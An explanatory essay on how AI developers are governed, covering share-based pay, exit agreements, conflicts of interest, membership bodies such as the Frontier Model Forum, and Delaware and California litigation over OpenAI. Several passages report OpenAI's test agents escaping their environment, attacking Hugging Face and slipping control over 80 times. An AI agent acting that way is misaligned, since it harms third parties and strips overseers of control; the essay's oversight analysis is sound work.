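Most people who test models or approve releases have some of their own money at stake. AI companies give their staff much of their pay in shares, which usually vest (become theirs to keep) gradually over several years. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

Making employees wait years to sell their shares can strengthen their financial incentive to report faults. Suppose a tester holds $5 million of shares and plans to sell them all next month. If she reports a fault that delays a launch and the price falls by 10 per cent, she loses $500,000. If she can't sell for three years, the price may have recovered from the delay by then, and she would still hold the shares if an accident ruined the company in the meantime.

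OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so staff mostly sell them in rounds the company organises. At Anthropic, many holders must wait until about May 2027 to sell most of theirs. Once a company is listed, the law also forbids employees to trade on important information it hasn't made public. A manager who wants to sell soon therefore has a reason to call a worrying test result minor, since a serious one could prevent her from selling.

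The sums are much larger for the people who make the final decision at Anthropic. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who became the Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, are both founders. Each has a holding worth nearly $20 billion, so each would lose almost $200 million if a delay cut the share price by 1 per cent. The pledge to give away 80 per cent would reduce the personal loss to about $40 million. People that wealthy may care little about losing $40 million, but the framework that Stelling and colleagues examined gives no vote to anyone with less at stake.

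### Exit terms that put vested shares at risk

OpenAI's former exit terms gave employees a more direct reason to keep quiet. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing staff could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign, or later broke, an agreement never to criticise the company. They also couldn't disclose that the agreement existed. An employee who left with $2 million of vested equity would have risked all of it by publicly describing a safety problem.

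Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company and expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the terms. Vox then published documents that gave the company similar powers, including some that Altman had signed. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise.

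The terms could have silenced people even if OpenAI never enforced them, because an employee deciding whether to speak couldn't rule out enforcement. The terms also reduced what directors, regulators and the public could learn from people who no longer needed the company's approval.

Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Its framework later ruled out agreements that could discourage staff from raising such concerns publicly. It also let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously and required a way to take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic at 90 per cent and OpenAI at 25 per cent on these protections.

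### Stakes in suppliers and customers

Altman received no shares in OpenAI when it restructured in October 2025, so he had less to gain directly from a higher valuation than most chief executives. But he has invested in companies that do business with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* values his stakes in about nine such companies at more than $2 billion in total. About $1.7 billion of that is in Helion, which is developing nuclear fusion and has discussed selling electricity to OpenAI.

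Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Taylor is chief executive of Sierra, which builds customer-service chatbots with OpenAI's models. The campaigners behind the report card call these interests a pattern of self-dealing. A congressional committee is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings. Neither the investigation nor the request is a finding that anyone broke a rule.

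Shortly before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who became directors in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers. A customer's chief executive might want new models quickly, or might worry more than most about unreliable ones.

D'Angelo's position bears most directly on safety. He was one of four members of the Safety and Security Committee when OpenAI set it up in its present form in September 2024. He owns shares in a major chip supplier, and if he is still on the committee, he helps decide whether OpenAI should pause work that uses chips. The mission-only rule forbids him to consider those shares when he votes, but nobody can check whether he follows it.

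The usual remedy is recusal, in which a person with a conflict of interest takes no part in the decision. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that Altman had recused himself from OpenAI's talks with Helion, and Taylor said that Altman had followed the company's policies and been open about his investments. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies and a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but it lets the board decide which of its members are independent. OpenAI hasn't published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

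Recusal works well for a single contract, where Altman can leave the room while others negotiate with Helion, but badly for a decision that affects a supplier indirectly. A six-month pause in training could hurt both Cerebras and Helion by reducing OpenAI's need for chips and electricity, but the board would probably describe it as a safety decision. If everyone with a stake in a supplier, a customer or OpenAI itself had to leave, too few people might be left to decide.

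### Proposals for stronger internal checks

Some reformers want every major developer to have a board committee for safety. Nine of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10 per cent or less on this measure. A committee gives employees somewhere to take their concerns and makes particular directors responsible for asking questions. OpenAI already had one when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a rule requiring a committee would also need to specify which incidents its members must be told about and how soon. With a duty to report any escape from a test environment within 24 hours, directors would have learned of the events of late May in time.

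*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies keep a register of consequential decisions. For each decision, it would record the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it and what happened afterwards. The challenge would have to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going ahead. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary.

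Their proposal covers decisions made well before a release, including which incidents staff classify as minor. It would have required someone to argue on 27 June for stopping the evaluation, and a different, named person to then take responsibility for letting it continue. That might have prompted a second look, though a challenger with the same incomplete information could have reached the same conclusion. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge a register mainly by how many decisions changed after a challenge. A company could inflate that number by proposing reckless plans and then correcting them, so the supervisor would need to read the cases as well as count them.

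Challengers also need to know that they won't suffer for objecting. In October 2026, Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. Three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The dispute doesn't prove that they lost their jobs because of what they found, but remaining employees who don't know the reasons for the dismissals may become more careful about what they write down. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep challengers' names out of the public summary, partly to protect junior staff.

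Internal auditors check whether a company follows its rules, and in most industries they report to directors rather than to the managers they examine. Seven of the 12 frameworks, including OpenAI's, received no credit for internal audit. Before the Hugging Face attack, auditors could have asked whether the monitoring tools ran on every evaluation of a dangerous model, without having to predict what the agents would do. Audits help less when the rules are inadequate. For instance, the annual outside reviews that Anthropic promised covered whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures had made its models safe.

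Changing how companies pay people would reduce the conflict of interest. A developer could pay its testers and risk officers entirely in cash, so that delaying a release would not cost them money. It would have to offer a lot of cash to compete with shares that might multiply in value, and safety staff without shares might lose standing among colleagues who had them. Or it could keep paying in shares but stop anyone who approves a model from selling them for two or three years after its release. Approvers would then lose money if a serious fault emerged in that time and the shares fell.

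Neither change would make the approver bear the full cost of a disaster. If a model did $500 billion of damage to the public and destroyed a company worth $100 billion, an executive who owned 1 per cent of the company would lose at most $1 billion. Longer waits before selling shares work best against faults that would hurt the company and be discovered within a few years, and less well against gambles whose worst results would fall mostly on other people.

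## How companies differ from voluntary membership organisations

Paying safety staff in cash would reduce their financial stake in a release, but shareholders would still choose the board in most companies. A more radical change would be to allocate votes by person instead of by share. In voluntary membership organisations, each member usually has one vote, however much money they contribute. Many clubs and trade associations work this way, as do some of the bodies through which AI companies cooperate on safety.

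### Six points of difference

The two forms typically differ as follows.

| | Company | Membership organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Anyone who can buy shares | Anyone who meets the admission rules |
| How votes are counted | By share | By member |
| Who owns the surplus | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares | The organisation itself, or in a cooperative the members |
| How one leaves | By selling the shares | By resigning, usually with nothing to sell |
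| What leaders owe | Loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders | Loyalty and care to the organisation and its purpose |
| How it raises money | Share sales, loans and revenue | Dues, donations, fees and loans |

Delaware law provides for stock corporations, which issue shares, and nonstock corporations, which have members. Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher (2020) note in *New Day for Nonstock Corporations* that Delaware has thousands of nonstock corporations, some of them run for profit.

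The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* gives each share one vote in a stock corporation and each member one vote in a nonstock corporation, unless the founding documents provide otherwise. For a vote to count, the default rule requires a quorum of a majority of the shares in a stock corporation but only a third of the members in a nonstock one. If 900 people own one share each, 451 must take part and as few as 226 can carry a motion, compared with 300 and 151 in a nonstock corporation with 900 members. In both forms, the candidates with the most votes join the board even if none has a majority.

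Delaware law lets nonstock corporations create classes of members with full, limited or no voting rights. A class can, for example, have a vote on one kind of transaction but not on who sits on the board. An association can therefore give its largest contributors most of the voting power and still legally be a membership organisation.

Leaders have similar duties in both kinds of organisation, because the Delaware Code's *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2012) applies much of company law to nonstock corporations by reading "members" for "stockholders" and "governing body" for "board of directors". Shareholders and members differ more in what they can do when they disagree with those leaders. A shareholder can sell his shares, and a company that wants to remove him normally has to pay for them. A member who resigns only stops paying dues, and the organisation may be able to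 expel her. Fioravanti (2025), a Delaware judge, heard a dispute among five siblings and their families over a nonstock corporation that held a rural property in Virginia. One faction claimed that the governing body had validly ended one brother's membership, while he argued that his removal had no effect.

### Why investors own most companies

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the standard explanation of who owns a firm in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). Investors, workers, customers and suppliers all deal with the firm, and any of them could own it. The owners have the right to control the firm and to keep whatever is left after it has paid everyone else. The other groups rely on contracts, which protect them badly if the firm can exploit them. Owning also has costs, because owners have to watch the managers, settle disagreements and bear the risk of failure. Hansmann argued that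 the owners tend to be the group whose ownership minimises the combined costs of contracting and owning across everyone who deals with the firm.

Suppose investor ownership of an AI developer would cost the investors $20 million a year in monitoring and disputes, and would leave workers and customers $40 million worse off through one-sided contracts, for a total of $60 million. If workers owned the developer, their disputes might cost $70 million, and outside financiers might charge an extra $100 million because they had no control. Worker ownership would then cost $170 million, even if it cost customers nothing.

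Investors mostly want the same thing, a higher return, so they can vote together easily. Workers with different jobs disagree about pay and which department should shrink. Hansmann pointed out that workers tend to own firms where they do similar jobs, such as law partnerships. Customers tend to own firms that could otherwise overcharge them, such as the electricity cooperatives that rural Americans set up.

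On this account, an AI developer is poorly suited to worker ownership. Its salespeople, chip engineers and safety researchers want different things, and it needs far more money than its employees have. If 5,000 employees had put up the $93.5 billion that Anthropic raised in its share sale, each would have had to contribute $18.7 million.

Hansmann's theory explains which form of ownership costs least for those who deal with the firm, but not which is safest for anyone else. Someone harmed by an AI-assisted attack may never have invested in the developer, worked for it or bought from it, so none of these forms of ownership would give them a vote.

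His explanation of nonprofits is more relevant to safety. Donors who pay for famine relief can't easily check whether the food arrived. They may trust a nonprofit more because nobody there can take home the money it saves by delivering less. The public can't easily check whether a developer tested a model properly either, which is an argument for putting a nonprofit in charge, though the nonprofit doesn't need members to do this job.

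### Associations, cooperatives and nonprofits without members

An association's members vote but don't share its surplus. A cooperative's members are its workers, customers or producers, and they usually divide the surplus according to how much they worked, bought or supplied, regardless of how much capital they put in. Many charities have no voting members, and their directors choose their own successors.

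Like those charities, the OpenAI Foundation appears to have no voting members. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors removed and replaced board members without a vote by members, which is strong evidence that it had none then. Only the Foundation's charter and bylaws could confirm whether that is still true. Its purpose is to benefit all of humanity, but its beneficiaries don't get a vote. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no voting members either, since its trustees elect one another. So neither of the bodies meant to protect these companies' missions is a membership organisation, and the public can't vote out the people who run them.

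### One release under three rules

Suppose a company asks its shareholders to vote on releasing a model, which real companies hardly ever do. Three investors hold 20 per cent of the shares each and support the release. The other 40 per cent belongs to 500 employees, who hold 0.08 per cent each. Of the employees, 450 oppose the release and 50 support it.

| Rule | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
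| One vote a share | 64 per cent (60 from investors, 4 from employees) | 36 per cent | Passes |
| One vote a person | 53 | 450 | Fails |
| Board with one reserved seat for each investor and two seats elected by employees | 3 | 2 | Passes |

Everyone holds the same views in every row. The third result depends on the number of seats. With four elected seats, the release would fail by four votes to three. Whoever drafts the rules can therefore decide many later votes in advance, and large contributors often help with the drafting.

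The table shows whose preference wins under each rule, but not whether the release is safe. The 450 employees might have seen alarming test results, or they might dislike the product.

### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways of responding to an organisation in decline. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. A believable threat to leave makes a complaint more effective. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty can keep them from leaving before their complaints are heard.

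Protest resignations weaken the opposition more in a membership organisation than in a company that counts votes by shares. If 400 of the 450 opponents resigned and lost their membership, the release would pass by 53 votes to 50. If the company counted shares, those employees could keep their vested shares after leaving, and the result would stay at 64 to 36. OpenAI had lost nearly half its AGI safety staff by August 2024. With an equal vote for every employee, those departures would have removed much of the support for caution.

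A worried shareholder who sells her shares takes no money out of the company, because someone else buys them, perhaps someone less worried. But when a member resigns from a membership organisation, it loses her future dues. If those dues make up a large part of the budget, her threat to leave can matter far more than her single vote.

### Equal votes at the Frontier Model Forum

Companies that develop the most advanced models set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety and security. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It has published guidance on testing models for biological risks, and in March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Our mission* says that members' fees fund it and that it is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business associations.

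According to the Frontier Model Forum's tax filing for the year to June 2024, reproduced on the data site Siviq, the Forum has one class of voting members, and each member appoints one director. Google therefore has no more seats than Anthropic. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, all of whom work for member companies, mostly in policy or public affairs.

The fees also seem to be equal. The filing shows $2 million of dues in a year when four companies had directors, and the annual report gives revenue of $3 million for the following year, when six did. Both figures work out to $500,000 per company. If the fees are equal, the Forum would lose a sixth of its income if a member left. Companies must promise at least three years of financial support when they join, which weakens any threat to leave until that period ends.

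The Forum had about $975,000 left over in its first year, nearly half its income, and kept it. A company could have paid that money to shareholders.

Equality among members does not guarantee outsiders any influence. According to its *Membership* page, the Frontier Model Forum requires applicants to show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, and to have safety reviews that could lead them to delay or suspend a release. The safety requirement is substantive, but the capability requirement excludes nearly every university, charity and customer. At its launch, the Forum said in *Our purpose* that an advisory board with a range of backgrounds would help to guide it. A 2024 version of *Our mission* repeated the plan, but the version online in September 2026 mentioned only the board of members' representatives.

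Members also contribute their employees' time. The tax filing lists each company director as working one hour a week and receiving no pay from the Forum, because their employers pay them. Most of the Forum's directors may want stricter safety rules, but a director who pressed for a rule that cost her employer billions would have to justify it to that employer.

The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research. The Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors created the fund in late 2023. The Meridian Institute, an independent body, managed it at first, but the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. In November 2025 the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. Some of them study risks from the members' own models, so the companies whose models are being studied now govern the organisation that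 chooses who gets the grants. The fund has paid for useful work, including a test of how well models can help with laboratory problems in virology, but this doesn't show whether the Forum would fund a project likely to embarrass a member.

### Reserved seats at the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation develops shared open-source software and standards for AI agents. It is a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts software used by many companies. Its top membership tier, Platinum, costs $350,000 and comes with a guaranteed seat on the governing board and influence over strategy, the budget and the approval of new technical projects, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page. All eight Platinum places are taken. NinjaTech AI, a software company that joined the foundation, names the holders as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare,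 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Gold membership of the Agentic AI Foundation, the tier below Platinum, costs $200,000. Gold members can nominate candidates for a seat that they share and fill by election. The eight Platinum members pay $2.8 million in total for eight guaranteed seats, while eight Gold members would pay $1.6 million in total with no guarantee that a candidate they nominated would win the shared seat.

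The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in October 2026 that it had more than 300 members, so fewer than 3 per cent of them hold the eight guaranteed seats. The imbalance has grown since February, when the foundation had 146 members. That month it also announced David Nalley of Amazon Web Services as chair of its governing board (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The new Gold members in October included the Gates Foundation, which could not have bought a Platinum seat while that tier was full.

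Reserved seats have a sensible purpose, since large companies might not pay for standards that hundreds of smaller ones could vote to change. Influence shared among eight competitors is also less dangerous than influence held by one, and this foundation has no authority over whether its members release a model. A safety body with the same rules would be more worrying, because its largest funders would be the companies it was meant to restrain.

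Leaving such a body is easy. The membership agreement of the x402 Foundation, another Linux Foundation project, lets members cancel with 30 days' notice before their first anniversary. The agreement bases general members' fees on their number of employees, including those of parent companies and subsidiaries.

Founding members can get a similar advantage even when board seats have no listed price. Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft took the founding board seats at a body that lets members use one another's AI patents, according to the Shared AI License Foundation (2026). Block and Figma joined as members, but the announcement lists no board seats for them.

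### Balanced seats at the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, has more than 100 partners, including companies, charities and universities. Its *Transparency and Governance* page says that its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofit organisations, and that partners contribute to its decisions but "never individually dictate" them. On a board of 12, the six company directors would need at least one vote from the nonprofit side to pass anything, however much money their companies gave.

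The Partnership has also changed its bylaws to enlarge the board and bring in more varied views, as Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* explains. But it is a charity that still receives contributions from companies as well as philanthropists, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). If companies supplied half the budget and threatened to withdraw it, the nonprofit directors could outvote them but might still have to dismiss staff.

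Balanced seats also don't oblige companies to follow advice. The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership in October 2020, saying it had not found that the organisation changed its corporate members' attitudes. On Hirschman's argument, after a critical group leaves, the remaining members may find it easier to agree, and the companies face less criticism.

Small organisations are at a disadvantage even when they stay. If a company assigns ten paid specialists to a working group and a charity sends one person for an afternoon a month, the company's staff will write most of the drafts. The charity can vote against a draft, but it will seldom have the time to write a better one. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the two have equal formal authority, but the company has much more real authority.

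### A standards authority run by its members

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create a stronger body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work in September 2026. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and are modelling it on FINRA, the American organisation that regulates securities brokers. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, it would set rules for reporting safety incidents, define what voluntary safety promises mean in practice and decide who is qualified to audit AI companies.

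FINRA differs from a voluntary association because American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and a government agency supervises it. A broker that leaves must give up most of its business. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the AI companies plan to go ahead without government oversight. Under that plan, a developer that disliked a ruling could resign and keep selling its models, so each large member would have something close to a veto over strict rules. Insurers or customers might discourage resignation by refusing to deal with non-members, but nothing in the reported plan guarantees that.

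The companies had not settled the body's membership rules in September, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Some people in the industry feared that the body could exclude competitors, especially developers of open-source models, from helping to write its standards. Meta and many of those developers were not expected to face the first evaluations, though they might later if their models became capable enough. Giving each member one vote would help the excluded companies only if the founders let them join. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July 2026 that early design choices would determine whether a body like FINRA worked, and who may join is one of those choices.

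### Whether members' votes would make an AI company safer

The main argument for giving members equal votes is that it prevents the wealthiest from having the most influence. An employee who would lose $10,000 from a delay has the same say as an investor who would lose $10 billion. Employees also see problems that outside shareholders don't, and it is harder to pressure 450 people individually than three. No leading AI developer decides releases by an equal vote of its members, so the argument relies on reasoning and on evidence from rather different organisations.

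Equal votes do little to limit financial influence if the voters share the same financial interest. Suppose 500 employees each own $5 million of shares, and a delay would cut the share price by 4 per cent. Each would lose $200,000, and would have the same reason to oppose the delay whether votes were counted per person or per share. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff backed Altman in November 2023, they had a share sale at risk, although money was only one of their reasons. A company could instead give votes to people without shares, such as safety staff paid in cash or representatives of the public. These voters would have no stake in the share price, but they might still fear for their jobs or depend on the company for grants.

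Members may also know too little to judge a release well. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how much more accurate a large group's majority vote can be than one person's judgment. If each of 503 people independently has a 55 per cent chance of judging a release correctly, their majority will be right about 99 per cent of the time, but if each has a 45 per cent chance, it will be right only about 1 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes independent judgments, so it fails if everybody relies on the same source, such as a reassuring message from the chief executive. The majority is then hardly more reliable than the message.

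Members could elect a few representatives to read the test results for them. This is a good solution to members' lack of knowledge, but it brings back a small board that depends on managers for information. The remaining difference from an ordinary board is that employees, rather than shareholders, could vote out a representative who approved a dangerous release at the next election.

When each member has one vote, a side can also win by recruiting new members. In the earlier example, the three investors and 50 employees could win by 451 votes to 450 if they brought in 398 friendly members. If joining cost $100, that would take $39,800. If votes followed shares, their opponents would have to buy just over 14 per cent of the company from them to win, which would cost more than $14 billion if the company were worth $100 billion. An organisation can defend itself with a waiting period or strict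 admission rules. Strict rules give power to whoever applies them, and few may qualify, as with the Frontier Model Forum's criteria.

Raising money is the most serious practical difficulty. An association can't offer investors a share of its profits, and a cooperative that gives each member one vote can't offer larger investors more control. The Forum's $3 million of revenue would have paid Anthropic's computing bill for little more than an hour at the mid-2026 rate.

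Anthropic's investors have supplied enormous sums without getting control in return, which weakens part of that objection. But they can share in the profits, and they trusted founders who own shares and so gain when investors do. They might demand much better terms from a company whose voters had no reason to care about its value.

Mixed forms are meant to keep investors' money while limiting their votes. The Delaware Code's *Voting rights of members and stockholders* describes a corporation with both members and stockholders. Each member has one vote, and the members elect at least a majority of the board. An AI developer organised this way could sell shares and let its employees, as members, elect most directors. Its board would resemble Anthropic's, where the trust normally elects four of seven directors, but hundreds of employees would vote instead of a handful of trustees. Those employees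 would know the company better than the trustees do and would usually have more to lose from a delay.

Companies can also adjust the votes on ordinary shares. In *Providence & Worcester Co. v. Baker* (1977), as summarised by Lexplug, Delaware's Supreme Court upheld an 1844 charter that limited large shareholders' votes by giving each holder one vote per share for the first 50 shares and one vote for every 20 shares after that. If each employee in the example had 80 shares and each investor 20,000, an employee would have 51 votes and an investor 1,047. The release would fail by 22,950 votes to about 5,700, although its supporters own 64 per cent of the company.

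An investor could get round that charter by spreading 20,000 shares among 400 friendly holders, which would restore all 20,000 votes. A charter can also make a share's votes depend on who owns it. The Delaware judge Laster upheld such a charter at the dating-app company Bumble, where each share carried ten votes while the founder or the main financial backer owned it, and one vote otherwise. A developer could try giving ten votes to each share its employees own. The 450 opponents would then win by 360,000 votes to 100,000. If one of them sold her 80 shares to an investor, those shares would carry 80 votes instead of 800.

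## Who can enforce a safety mission

Someone who believes the directors have put money before the company's stated purpose can challenge them in court only if the law gives that person a right to sue, known as standing. Shareholders can have standing to sue the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), while the state has the main power to sue over a charity.

### The duty to balance

The Delaware Code requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' returns, the stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each. A director satisfies this duty if she is informed, has no conflict of interest and avoids any decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

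The law gives a board a stronger reason to study a danger than to avoid it. Suppose a board reads the test results for a new model and releases it after two weeks because a rival is about to launch, although its safety team asked for three more months. A court would probably accept that decision. If the directors had never asked for the results, they would have trouble showing that they were informed.

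Directors also face little personal risk. Many Delaware charters free them from paying damages for careless decisions, though a charter can't do this for disloyalty or bad faith. By default, the Code treats a failure to balance the required interests as neither, unless the director had a conflict of interest. A shareholder who won such a case might get an order against the decision but no money from the directors. A developer that wanted its directors to take the duty more seriously could write its charter to treat such a failure as disloyalty or bad faith.

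PBCs must also report to their shareholders at least every two years on how well they have promoted the public benefit. The board sets the objectives and the standards for measuring success, so a developer could report how many tests it ran and leave out how often its safety team asked for more time. The company doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery applied these rules and held that PBC directors do not have to get the highest price when control of the company changes hands. According to Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, MPower Financing, a student lender, was running short of cash and risked breaching its loan agreements. A committee of independent directors accepted new financing from two existing lenders, whose combined stake would rise from about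 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched properly for a better offer.

The judge dismissed the claim. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was independent and challenged only its attention to their financial interests, not how it had balanced those against the other two. The court left open whether judges might sometimes look more closely at whether the balance was reasonable. The shareholders wanted a better deal for themselves, so the case doesn't show how a court would treat a shareholder who complained that directors had neglected the public.

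### Two per cent or $2 million

Only large shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At an unlisted PBC, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. At a listed one, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 per cent.

Anthropic's listing made such a suit far easier to bring. At the offer price of $83, plaintiffs would need about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million, so 400 people holding $5,000 each could meet the threshold together. If the 2 per cent rule still applied, they would need about $22 billion of shares.

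OpenAI is still unlisted. At its May 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the 2 per cent stake needed to sue was worth about $17 billion. Microsoft and SoftBank own enough to sue, but they have a lot to gain from growth. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, could probably sue alone too. He testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the case for dismissing Altman in 2023, could not sue alone, because his stake of about $7 billion is less than 1 per cent.

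People who own no shares can't use this route. Under the Code, PBC directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person benefits from the company's public purpose or is affected by its conduct. If a model helped someone attack a hospital, the hospital might sue the developer for negligence, but it couldn't sue the directors for striking the wrong balance. A campaign group could buy $2 million of Anthropic's shares, but it would generally have to do so before a risky release, because someone suing on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the directors made the decision.

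A smaller shareholder can still sue over a complete failure of oversight. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because his complaint suggested that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI developer's directors would face a similar claim if they had no way of hearing about dangerous tests. A safety committee makes the claim much harder to win, even if the committee learns of an incident late.

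### Charities and their attorneys general

A state attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries and can investigate the charity's transactions, ask a court to recover misused assets and seek the removal of directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used these powers to obtain commitments from OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent for an attorney general to supervise.

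This power can cover conflicts of interest. The campaign coalition EyesOnOpenAI wrote to California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, about OpenAI leaders' shares in the chipmaker Cerebras. The group claimed, as quoted by ArcaMax, that the holdings triggered California's procedures for approving self-dealing by a charity's directors. OpenAI could reply that its for-profit business was buying the chips, not the charity.

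Campaigners can send evidence to an attorney general but can't make him act on it. According to the Economic Security Project, the same coalition also asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI and assess whether the Foundation's governance protects against conflicts. If he thinks the agreement is working, the coalition has little legal recourse.

Attorneys general can also feel financial pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An official who obtained a court order halting OpenAI's training could reduce his own state's tax revenue. Attorney General Bonta sued anyway, but this pressure could still affect what he asks for or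 accepts in a settlement.

### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk sued as a donor to enforce OpenAI's mission. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) opened with claims for breach of contract, but at trial he mainly claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. He said Altman and Brockman had turned the charity he helped fund into a money-making business, and he accused Microsoft of aiding them.

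According to Musk's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), he asked California Attorney General Bonta to join his suit against OpenAI as a plaintiff and, when Bonta did not agree, named him as a defendant instead. Bonta asked the court to dismiss him from the case (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025). In April 2025 his office declined to join Musk, saying it did not see how the suit served the public interest (Mathew, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2025).

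Musk asked the court to return more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the restructuring, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* puts the sum at $150 billion. He didn't seek the money for himself, but he owned a competing AI company that would have gained if OpenAI had lost its leaders and its access to investors.

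On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and the jury found that he had known as early as 2021 about the conduct he complained of. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, along with those against Microsoft.

Gulf News' *Statute of limitations* (2026) notes that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyer said afterwards that the company would remain faithful to its mission, and Musk said that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The verdict supports neither claim. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal, but appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's finding about when someone knew something.

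Time limits on lawsuits make a mission particularly hard to enforce because a company can move away from it gradually. A donor who sues over the first small change may have little harm to show, but if they wait for a serious breach, the time limit may have started running years earlier. California's Attorney General generally has ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so he could still challenge conduct that a donor no longer can. But Bonta agreed not to object to the 2025 restructuring, so he is unlikely to ask a court to undo it.

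### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws that apply to ordinary businesses as well as charities. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its law on public nuisances, which are activities that harm or endanger a considerable number of people.

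The complaint alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls on its experiments but broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It attributes the attack on Hugging Face to a culture that put growth before safety. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and IBTimes UK points out that they were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

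Bonta could win without proving why OpenAI took these risks. A misleading promise about safeguards can violate the Unfair Competition Law whether the company neglected the safeguards to save money or because its engineers were careless. The court may therefore never decide whether OpenAI put growth before safety, although the state could use the case to obtain budgets and internal messages that help show whether it did. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering earlier subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

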